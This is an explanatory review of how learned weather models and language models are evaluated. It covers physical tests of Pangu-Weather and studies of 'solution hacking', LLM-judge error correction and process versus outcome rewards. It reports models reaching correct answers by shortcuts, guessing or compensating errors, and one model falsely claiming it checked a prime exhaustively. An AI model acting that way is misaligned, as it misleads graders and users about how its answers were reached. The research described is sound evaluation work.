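Since about 2022, several groups have released weather models that learn from past data instead of solving physical equations. One of them, Pangu-Weather, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather (a *reanalysis*) that combines observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather takes a map of the atmosphere and predicts the map some hours later, and it can use its own prediction as the next input. Such models rival the best physics-based forecasts on standard scores and run far faster.

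A physics-based model is designed to have properties such as conservation of mass, so if one is missing, its programmers have made a mistake. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that a learned model can at best learn these properties from its data. Finding them in a few cases gives less reason to expect them in the next, because nothing in the design guarantees them. Bröcker and colleagues therefore ask how to tell whether such a model gets "the right answer for the right reason".

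The usual score can even reward an unrealistic forecast. Suppose a storm with winds 20 m/s above normal will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town has a squared error of zero half the time and 400 + 400 = 800 the other half, because a wrong choice counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so the average is 400. A forecast of winds 10 m/s above normal in both towns describes weather that cannot happen, but it scores better because its error is always 100 + 100 = 200.

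Hazen had complained about the same double penalty for tornado forecasts, but it matters more when developers train a model to minimise the score. The World Meteorological Organization's article *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that the choice of score then shapes the model's behaviour and that some scores produce forecasts that are too smooth. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same score.

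### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

A weather model could in principle get good scores by matching patterns in past weather without representing how the atmosphere works. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather for this by adding artificial disturbances to an average atmosphere, which was smoother than any map in the training data. The physical effects of a local disturbance take time to spread, but Hakim and Masanam expected the model to respond all over the globe at once, since nothing in its training ruled that out.

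They first had to keep the average atmosphere $\bar{x}$ from changing by itself. If $N$ is one step of Pangu-Weather, $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere and $f$ is any steady disturbance, they calculated

$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\big[N(\bar{x})-\bar{x}\big]+f.$$

The term in brackets is the change the model would make to the undisturbed average atmosphere. Subtracting it keeps that average fixed, so everything that happens in the experiment comes from the disturbance.

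One experiment steadily warmed the air near the equator, around the longitude of Indonesia, by 0.1°C per day. Theory predicts winds converging along the equator, a rotating circulation on either side of it, and a chain of waves that spreads towards the poles. The model produced all three. The response began near the heating, grew over 20 days, and was stronger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter and the winds guide such waves better.

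Another experiment placed a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific. In reality, such a trough often produces a surface storm farther east, and the two line up vertically as the storm matures. In Pangu-Weather, the storm appeared within two days and was almost directly below the trough by day four. Smaller storms resembling the *polar lows* of the winter Pacific also formed behind it. With average summer conditions, the main storm was much weaker and no polar lows formed, as expected.

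For the third test, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure with no wind around it. Outside the tropics, large-scale winds normally blow along the lines of equal pressure, a state called *geostrophic balance*. Air that starts at rest should first move towards the low and then turn, because of the Earth's rotation, until it flows around the low. After one hour, the model's winds blew inwards at about 5 m/s. After three hours they had reached about 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and after six hours they were nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The low also became shallower, as it should when some of its energy goes into the wind. The timing was reasonable, since a pendulum's plane of swing at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn relative to the ground.

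In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Hurricanes usually need a disturbance of some strength to start, and they get their energy from moist air. In the model, systems whose pressure was less than about 5 hPa below normal did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the air, a system that had become a hurricane in the original run quickly decayed.

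These results are hard to explain if the model only matches its input to similar weather in its training data. The low without wind is the best evidence, because past weather maps contain almost nothing like it, yet the winds changed in the right direction, in the right order and at about the right speed. The hurricane test is weaker evidence because dry air and the absence of hurricanes go together in the training data, so the model could have learned that association without representing how condensation heats a storm.

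Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves, judged most of the results by their general pattern, and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Bröcker and colleagues also cite a later, contrary finding by Selz and Craig that tiny errors in the starting conditions do not grow as fast in learned models as they do in the real atmosphere.

### Testing physical consistency

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, replaced such general judgments with nine measurements. They examined ten-day forecasts starting on each day of 2020 from three learned models, a physics-based model (IFS HRES) and a hybrid (NeuralGCM) that combines physical equations with learned components. The measurements cover the conservation of mass and energy, the amount of fine detail in the winds, and balances between variables. Some of the results were:

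| Model | Drift in total water vapour over 10 days (% per day) | Finest detail kept after 12 hours (km) | Finest detail kept after 10 days (km) | Excess departure from geostrophic balance after 10 days (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS HRES | −0.10 | 112 | 112 | 0.17 |
| NeuralGCM | +0.02 | 315 | 315 | −0.50 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 269 | 505 | 1.76 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 320 | 1,127 | 2.08 |
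| FuXi | no humidity data | 334 | 3,128 | 28.79 |

The drift is relative to the trend in ERA5. The detail columns give the wavelength below which a forecast has less than half the wind energy of ERA5. In GraphCast's forecasts, this wavelength more than triples in ten days as the forecasts become smoother, which lowers their squared error. FuXi's winds and pressures gradually stop matching each other.

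Pangu-Weather departs only moderately from geostrophic balance, which fits its good performance in the experiment with the windless low. But it steadily dries the atmosphere, an error that Hakim and Masanam's experiments were not designed to find.

A forecast can also be too well balanced. The real atmosphere constantly departs a little from its ideal balances, for example in storms, so Kasteleyn and colleagues compared each model's departures with those in ERA5 rather than with zero. Several days into the forecast, the learned models were closer than ERA5 to the ideal balance between pressure and gravity, probably because they had smoothed away natural irregularities.

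The ranking of the models depends on the reference data. On one measure of how temperature falls with height, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed better than the physics-based model, but the order reversed when Kasteleyn and colleagues compared the physics-based forecasts with the analysis used to start them instead of with ERA5. ERA5 also does not conserve mass and energy exactly, and NeuralGCM's good conservation results relied on surface pressures taken from ERA5.

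### Testing whether the weather develops correctly

A weather model can obey conservation laws and still make wrong forecasts. For example, a model that moved every storm in the wrong direction could still conserve the total mass of the air. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three properties: accuracy, physical consistency, and *dynamical fidelity*, which is whether the model's weather develops in the same way as real weather. The paper proves that any incomplete set of physical constraints can allow models whose weather develops differently.

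To measure dynamical fidelity, Lassen and colleagues studied the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale circulation around the Arctic. They chose 772 winter dates when the index was close to neutral in the lower stratosphere and searched ERA5 for conditions that predicted how it would change over the next ten days. Experts chose the kinds of variables to search, such as the strength of planetary waves and the heat they carry, and the search was used to find which ones were useful. To guard against coincidences, the team kept only relationships that held up in winters left out of the search and that were stronger than those in shuffled data.

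This left 672 sets of conditions, each with its own group of dates. They ran three learned models from those dates and compared the average index in each group with the average in ERA5. For days six to ten, the errors were:

| Model | Temperature error (°C) | Error in the average index, all groups | Error in the average index, groups with a strong fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
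| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

FengWu had the most accurate temperatures, but Pangu-Weather best reproduced how the circulation developed. This is partly because the temperature error covers the whole globe, while the index covers only the circulation around the Arctic. But when the index fell strongly, FengWu's individual forecasts of it were also more accurate than GraphCast's, even though its group averages were further off. FengWu's errors must have been more one-sided, so they did not cancel in the average. Such a systematic error suggests that the model handles a particular situation wrongly, and a score averaged over individual forecasts hides it.

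The 672 relationships are predictive but not necessarily causal. Some use conditions from up to 30 days before the forecast, which the models do not receive as input, so a model can fail for lack of information even if it represents the process well. Most of the winters fall between 1979 and 2017, the period covered by Pangu-Weather's training data, so its result might be worse on new winters.

### Whether users need a realistic mechanism

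Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, argues that evaluators of learned models should add *falsification* to their usual methods. Verification compares each forecast with what happened, and diagnostics compare the general statistics of forecasts and observations. Falsification uses scientific knowledge to reject forecasts that describe something physically impossible, without needing to observe the outcome. A forecast that passes may still be wrong, because physically possible weather may not occur on a given day.

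Ben-Bouallègue also gives the case against demanding too much realism, which is sometimes desirable but not necessary. Physics-based forecasts contain artefacts too, and someone who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow mainly needs an accurate forecast. For example, GraphCast's excess water, at 0.18% per day, comes to less than 2% over a ten-day forecast, which may not matter if the rain is in the right place. If the drift continued at that rate for a year, it would increase atmospheric water vapour by about two-thirds, making the model useless for simulating climate.

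Good scores can also hide errors that matter to users. When Storm Ciarán struck north-western Europe in November 2023, learned models generally predicted its track well but underestimated its strongest winds, which matter for decisions such as whether to close a bridge.

A learned model might also be right for a valid reason that nobody has recognised. Lassen and colleagues see it as a strength that such models are not limited to the processes in existing physics-based schemes. Training rewards any relationship that improves predictions, whether it is a known mechanism, a real regularity that scientists have missed, or a shortcut. An evaluator who required the model to follow familiar steps would reject shortcuts, but would also wrongly reject real regularities that scientists have missed.

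This objection applies to tests that prescribe a particular method, but not to most of the tests described here. Whatever method a model such as Pangu-Weather uses, its winds must turn around a low and its forecasts must conserve mass. Lassen and colleagues also took the relationships they tested from the data, so a model could reproduce them by unfamiliar means. A model that passes may be using an unknown but sound method, but undiscovered physics cannot justify a forecast that creates water from nothing.

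### Known equations and independent measurements

Meteorologists can run these tests because they have two sources of knowledge outside the model. The first is the equations of motion, which describe how the wind should respond to a new area of low pressure, so Hakim and Masanam knew what to look for before they ran Pangu-Weather. The second is observation by satellites, buoys and weather stations, which can measure intermediate quantities such as wind, humidity and droplet size without a model because these quantities have a fixed physical meaning. The tests are weaker where either source is lacking, as in the Pacific, where buoys are sparse.

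A grader can check each written step of a language model's solution to a maths problem against the rules of mathematics, which take the place of the physical equations. But the text has no counterpart to the buoys' independent measurements. The model writes the intermediate steps itself, so a grader can check whether they are valid but not whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

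## Evidence from graded solutions: how often correct answers have invalid reasoning

The most direct way to measure how often correct answers have invalid reasoning is to grade the reasoning in correct solutions. Researchers have used scientists, mathematics students, language models and a computer program as graders, and their estimates range from under 1% of correct answers to about half.

### Solution hacking

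Ren and colleagues use the term *solution hacking* for reaching a correct answer by taking a shortcut at an essential step instead of using the ability the question was meant to test. They apply three criteria. The shortcut must replace a step that matters for the question's purpose, so guessing an incidental value doesn't count. It must bypass the intended ability, so differing from the reference solution isn't enough. And the reasoning must fail to establish the answer, for example by showing only that a candidate meets some of the conditions.

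Two chemistry solutions both tested a candidate answer, but the graders counted only the first as a hack. In the first, a model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it has the stated 81% of metal by mass, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it didn't rule them out. In the second, a model asked to identify the salt of an unknown metal began by deriving an equation that every possible salt had to satisfy. It then tried iron, checked all the conditions, and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

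### Whether search and recall are flaws

The leading example of a hack, the search for six consecutive primes with a given product, doesn't fit this definition well. Ren and colleagues argue that the search shows only that the primes it found match the product, but here a match proves the answer. Whether search is an accepted method for this question is still in dispute and depends on what the question's author wanted to measure.

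The example is also unusual, since numerical search made up 9% of the hacks in mathematics and about 1% in physics and chemistry. In physics, 66% of hacks consisted of guessing or recalling a formula, and in chemistry 60% consisted of guessing the answer and checking that it fits. These shares are rough, because an earlier version of the judge chose the same category as the experts only 48% of the time. In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. It got stuck on the tension, wrote that it would recall a known fact because time was short, and correctly answered that the rope forms a parabola.

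Recalling the fact is a problem here because the question asked for a derivation, and the model's score would count as evidence that it can derive such things. For most purposes recall would be fine, and a physicist might well do the same. The objection doesn't apply to tests meant to measure knowledge. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of knowledge questions, and Ren and colleagues advise against using it on subjects where the aim is to test recall.

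### The experts and the judge

To get reliable labels, Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions from three leading models to 21 experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry. The experts didn't know which model had written a solution or what the automatic judge had decided. They found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions: 45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry. The experts later rechecked their own labels, but only one expert labelled each solution, so the study doesn't measure how often two experts would have agreed.

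Ren and colleagues deliberately picked many solutions that their first judge had flagged, because a random sample would have contained too few hacks to study. The 35.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often models take shortcuts. The first judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 grading Gemini's own solutions, and it agreed with the experts 71.6% of the time. The final judge is a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and it agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. No model votes on its own solutions, so the other two must both find a hack for a solution to count as one.

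The main published figures all come from the final panel, but they don't all count the same thing:

| Figure | Solutions counted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% on easy problems | all | leading models |
| 28.3% on competition problems, 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam | all | eleven, including much weaker ones |
| 16.1% and 26.3% on the same two sets | all | only the strongest version in each family |
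| 8.2% to 44.1% on the two sets combined | only those with correct answers | each of the eleven separately |

The rise from 2.2% to 37.4% overstates the effect of difficulty, because the harder sets also include weaker models. With only the strongest models, the rate still rises to 26.3%. These rates count shortcuts whether or not the answer was correct, even though the definition of a hack requires a correct answer.

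The study used different judges for some of its other results. It used the first, single judge to find that models take more shortcuts when an answer is easy to guess and check. To compare successive versions of a model, it used one outside judge for each model family. Under the outside judge, the rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

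To show how much shortcuts add to a model's score, Ren and colleagues calculate its *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of all questions that it answers correctly without a hack. Let $C=1$ if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $H=1$ if the solution is a hack and 0 otherwise. Then

$$DAA=\mathbb{E}[C(1-H)]=\text{accuracy}\times(1-h),$$

where $h$ is the share of correct answers that are hacks. Five of the eleven models scored as follows:

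| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers flagged, $h$ (%) | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven, but the adjustment puts Kimi-K3 first and moves Gemini from fifth place to second. Gemini's rise is partly due to the voting rule. Any two of the three judges could flag a Kimi-K3 solution, while the only two judges left for Gemini both had to agree. Given the same opinions, Gemini's rule can never flag more solutions than Kimi-K3's. On one sample of 300 solutions, requiring all three models to agree, instead of a majority, lowered the share flagged from 29.5% to 22.0%.

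### Correcting for the judge's errors

On the expert-labelled solutions, the panel had a recall of 0.61 and a false alarm rate of 0.17, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Its misses slightly outnumbered its false alarms, so it flagged 32.4% of the solutions, compared with the experts' 35.2%. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that all their hack rates are lower bounds.

That doesn't follow, because the balance between the two kinds of error depends on how common hacks are. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions is truly flawed, and a judge has recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$. The judge flags a share $r$ of the flawed solutions and a share $f$ of the sound ones, so the rate it reports is

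$$q=rp+f(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language models used as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, it works only if the judge is better than random guessing, meaning $r > f$. The denominator $r-f$ is the score that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley scored 0.52, and the panel of language models scores 0.44.

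As Lee and colleagues show, a judge's raw rate is too high when flaws are rare and too low when they are common. The changeover comes at $p=f/(f+1-r)$, which is about 30% for this panel. If its error rates were the same everywhere, it would overstate the hack rate on any set where fewer than 30% of solutions are hacks. The correction would change the three main figures like this:

| Problems | Rate the panel reports (%) | Corrected rate (%) |
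|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2 | −33 |
| Competition | 28.3 | 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4 | 46 |

A rate of −33% is impossible, so the panel's error rates can't be the same on every set of problems. If the panel is better than chance on easy problems, its false alarm rate there can be at most 2.2%, far below the 17% in the expert sample. That is plausible, since a judge has little to misread in a short textbook solution. The correction allows the share of flawed solutions to differ between two sets but assumes that flaws are equally easy to spot in both. This assumption fails even within the expert sample, where the panel's recall was 0.76 in mathematics and 0.44 in chemistry. In one case, the first judge accepted a model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867.

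The sample also includes extra solutions that the first judge flagged, so it contains too many that look suspicious, whether or not they are hacks. Both recall and the false alarm rate are therefore probably higher in it than in ordinary output. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem with a different correction for the first judge, using the share of its flags that experts confirmed and the share of its passes that experts rejected. Oversampling flagged solutions changes neither share. For the three strongest models, this correction raised the estimated hack rate in every subject, for example from about 13% to 22% in physics. This is good evidence that the first judge undercounted hacks on hard problems, but it doesn't provide a correction for the final panel or for easy problems.

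Even if the error rates were stable, the correction would be imprecise, because dividing by 0.44 more than doubles any error in $q$. The limited size of the expert sample alone would give the corrected 46% a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Comparing two models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a biology test in which judges graded answers instead of reasoning. One model, Gemma 3, was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers ($r-f=0.09$) than on Qwen's (0.38). When Fiedler used separate error rates for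 each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The ranking of the eleven models by derivation-adjusted accuracy could also be wrong if the judge was more reliable on some models than on others.

### Olympiad solutions graded as proofs

Human graders avoid some of these problems if there are few enough solutions to read. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that had learned from rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning, and each grade went through three rounds of review by different people. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. For the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather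 than a proof, the results were:

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of problems from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but gave sound solutions to only 39.7%. Half of the correct answers therefore lacked sound reasoning. (In their text, Guo and colleagues say that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions are flawed, but in their own counts 57.7%, or 30 out of 52, is the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning.)

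The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad comes from only 13 solutions. If 20% of such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The strict grading standard also matters, because olympiad questions often ask for all the numbers or functions with some property. A few trials may be enough to find them, and the hard part is proving that there are no others. A model that skips the proof has the right answer but an incomplete argument. Guo and colleagues attribute 34% of the flawed solutions to guessing and 60% to logical fallacies. The grades show that these models rarely produced a full proof with a correct olympiad answer, but not that they found the answers by luck.

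### Checking every step with a program

A program can grade solutions without errors of judgment if it has a record of how the parts of each problem depend on each other. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of artificial school arithmetic problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs each salt marsh contains.

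To keep numbers small, all arithmetic starts again from zero at 23, as a clock does at 12, so 39 becomes 16. The generator stores a *dependency graph*, a record of which quantities go into each of the others:

| Quantity | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Glands per manatee | manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | ilea and glands per manatee | 18 + 21 = 39, which becomes 16 |
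| Organs per marsh | manatees per marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

The answer doesn't depend on the walruses, so a good solution ignores them. The program checks that a model's solution defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities in the graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step gives the quantity in the question.

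Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer problems, with 4,096 problems at each length:

| Operations | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 83.3 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 58.0 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

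The model's training data contained no invalid solutions, and its training did not reward hiding them. Invalid reasoning became common simply because the problems were longer than those in the training data.

The 750 invalid solutions on the longest problems are a mixed group:

| Reason for rejection | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse the text | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantities but got the right value | 234 |
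| A step got a wrong value, which the model later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A step got a wrong value that left the answer unchanged in some other way | 24 |
| Missing, unknown or misplaced quantities | 21 |

The 119 cases closely resemble compensating errors, since multiplying by zero cancels the effect of any earlier mistake. The 352 unreadable solutions are harder to interpret, because a garbled sentence doesn't necessarily reflect a bad inference. Without them, the rate would be 398 out of 2,024, or about 20%.

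Some of the 234 may be mathematically valid. In the manatee problem, a model could add the ilea to the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands per manatee. The program would reject this step, but a human grader could reasonably accept it because the problem states that the two numbers are equal. The program also accepts some invalid steps, because it doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply. On the longest problems, it passed 109 solutions with wrong answers.

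Just over half of the 750 solutions were readable, used only quantities they had defined, and contained no arithmetic mistakes. A grader could find the fault in these solutions only by comparing each step with the problem.

### Training on shuffled or unrelated reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged reasoning, always with the correct final answer. For some models they shuffled the words and symbols in the first part of each solution into an unreadable block and left the rest intact. For another they replaced each solution with one from an unrelated problem. A further model learned to give the answer with no reasoning at all. Their accuracy was:

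| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

None of the models trained on shuffled or unrelated reasoning wrote a solution that passed the program's checks. Yet the model with 10% shuffling was as accurate as the one trained on valid reasoning. Its two-point lead on the longest problems is within the variation between runs, since two runs of the same training differed by ten points. With 30% shuffling, accuracy on 15-operation problems was still three times that of the model without reasoning. The shuffled block contains the right names and numbers and comes before readable steps, so it can help the model even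 though nobody could follow it as an argument.

The model that wrote unrelated reasoning scored 81.7%, but the model that wrote no reasoning did better, so the unrelated text apparently added nothing. The high score is less surprising given that most of the problems in that column are short, and both models could solve nearly all problems of up to four operations without useful written steps. On the longest problems, both scored close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

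A model's reasoning can also look purposeful because it imitates purposeful solutions in its training data. Earlier researchers took the lack of unnecessary steps in a model's iGSM solutions as a sign that it plans which quantities it needs. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculate every quantity in the problem, it mostly did the same. They also gave the original model familiar problems with a different question at the end. On 20-operation problems, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all of those steps belonged to the calculation for the original question. The rate was still low, so the model usually adapted to the new question, but less reliably than the standard test implied.

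Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid text does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and they did not test whether the text faithfully reflected that reasoning. The model without written reasoning still scored 87.6%, so whatever calculation produced that result must have happened internally. The researchers also warn against applying their percentages directly to commercial models that are far larger and learn from very different data.

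### Why the rates differ

These studies disagree about how often correct answers have invalid reasoning partly because they count different things. Ren and colleagues count the search for six primes as a hack, but a grader who checks only whether each step follows would accept it. That grader would reject a solution with a slip in a side calculation, which Ren and colleagues would not count as a hack. They measured the difference by running an automatic checker for false steps on 226 correct solutions. It flagged 53% of the solutions without a hack and passed 15% of those with one.

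Even among studies of false steps, the rate depends on which errors count. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of 154 correct physics answers (16%), but the rate falls to about 1% if only a failure of the main argument counts. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories of error, which range from errors that don't affect the answer to "miracle steps", which jump to the right result without a derivation.

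Judges also differ in strictness when they have the same instructions, so the reported rate depends on which judge a study uses. Ren and colleagues had all three of their judges grade a sample of 300 solutions. Claude flagged 25.8%, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%.

The choice of models has a similar effect. The 50% from MathOlympiadEval is for two models from 2025, and among Ren and colleagues' eleven models, the weakest had five times Gemini's rate. The iGSM experiment is the clearest evidence that difficulty matters by itself, because the rate rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems got harder, while the model, definition and grader stayed the same.

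We should expect some of this rise even if the model is no more inclined to take shortcuts. Suppose valid reasoning gives a correct answer 90% of the time and invalid reasoning 30% of the time. If 90% of a model's attempts at easy problems are valid, invalid reasoning accounts for 0.03 out of 0.84, or 4%, of its correct answers. If only 30% of its attempts at hard problems are valid, the share is 0.21 out of 0.48, or 44%. Test designers replace easy questions with harder ones when models start to get nearly everything right, and this will tend to increase the share of correct answers that have invalid reasoning.

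## Evidence from training experiments: rewarding steps instead of answers

Grading solutions shows how often correct answers have invalid reasoning, but not why. One possible cause is outcome supervision, which rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. The main alternative is *process supervision*, which trains or scores a model by its individual reasoning steps. Researchers can test whether outcome supervision is a cause by training copies of a model in different ways and comparing their reasoning.

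Process supervision marks the pupil's step of crossing out the 6s in 16/64 as wrong, even though the answer is right. It also gives more information about wrong answers. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong, while process supervision credits the first six steps.

### How a process reward model works

People can't check every step of the huge number of solutions that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a *process reward model* to score the steps. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability $r_i$ that step $i$ is correct. It learns from steps with labels, $y_i=1$ for a correct step and $y_i=0$ for a wrong one, and training adjusts it to maximise

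$$\sum_i \big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

An *outcome reward model* learns the same way, but from a single label for the whole solution, which usually records only whether the final answer was right.

Either kind of reward model can supply the reward while a language model trains or choose among finished solutions. In *best-of-N selection*, the language model writes $N$ solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A common score is the product of the step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. A solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81, which beats the 0.39 scored by a solution with three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.40. But the product puts long solutions at a disadvantage, since a solution with 20 steps at 0.95 scores only 0.36. Some developers use the lowest step score instead.

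### Reasoning errors among correct answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Annotators read each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake, if any. This directly measures how often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning.

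Their headline result, a fall in this share from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two different models and does not measure the effect of process supervision. Google's PaLM, an earlier and larger model that had only seen a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 14.0%. A DeepMind model scored 3.4% after it was trained first to imitate human solutions and then with an *outcome* reward model. The same model scored 3.8% with a process reward model.

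Comparisons between versions of the DeepMind model are more informative:

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
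| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own solutions preferred by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Imitating human-written solutions is a form of process supervision, because the model learns from every step. In the first two rows, the two kinds of training give almost the same number of wrong answers, but flawed reasoning is nearly twice as common among the correct answers of the model that learned from answers alone. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a solution counts as flawed only when both annotators found a mistake, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

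Some of the flaws may also be errors in wording more than in logic. In an example that Uesato and colleagues chose as especially bad, the question asks how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then correctly multiplied six by two.

The model in the last row of the table learned almost entirely from final answers, yet it had surprisingly few flawed solutions. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the reward model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. Learning to recognise bad steps from final answers depends on bad steps usually leading to wrong answers, as they do in school arithmetic. Where a bad method often gets the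 right answer, the same training could teach the reward model to give that method high scores.

### A process reward model trained on 800,000 labels

Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on only 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the solutions. People labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral (technically valid but misleading or unhelpful), and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model rated highly.

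In the main test, the language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solution that the process reward model ranked highest had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, versus 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

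The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on three kinds of label: one for each step, one for whether all the steps were correct, and one for whether the final answer was correct. The step labels worked best and the final-answer labels worst. The last two kinds both give each solution a single label, but they differ when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference in performance between them to these solutions, which suggests that counting such solutions as successes in training makes the reward model worse.

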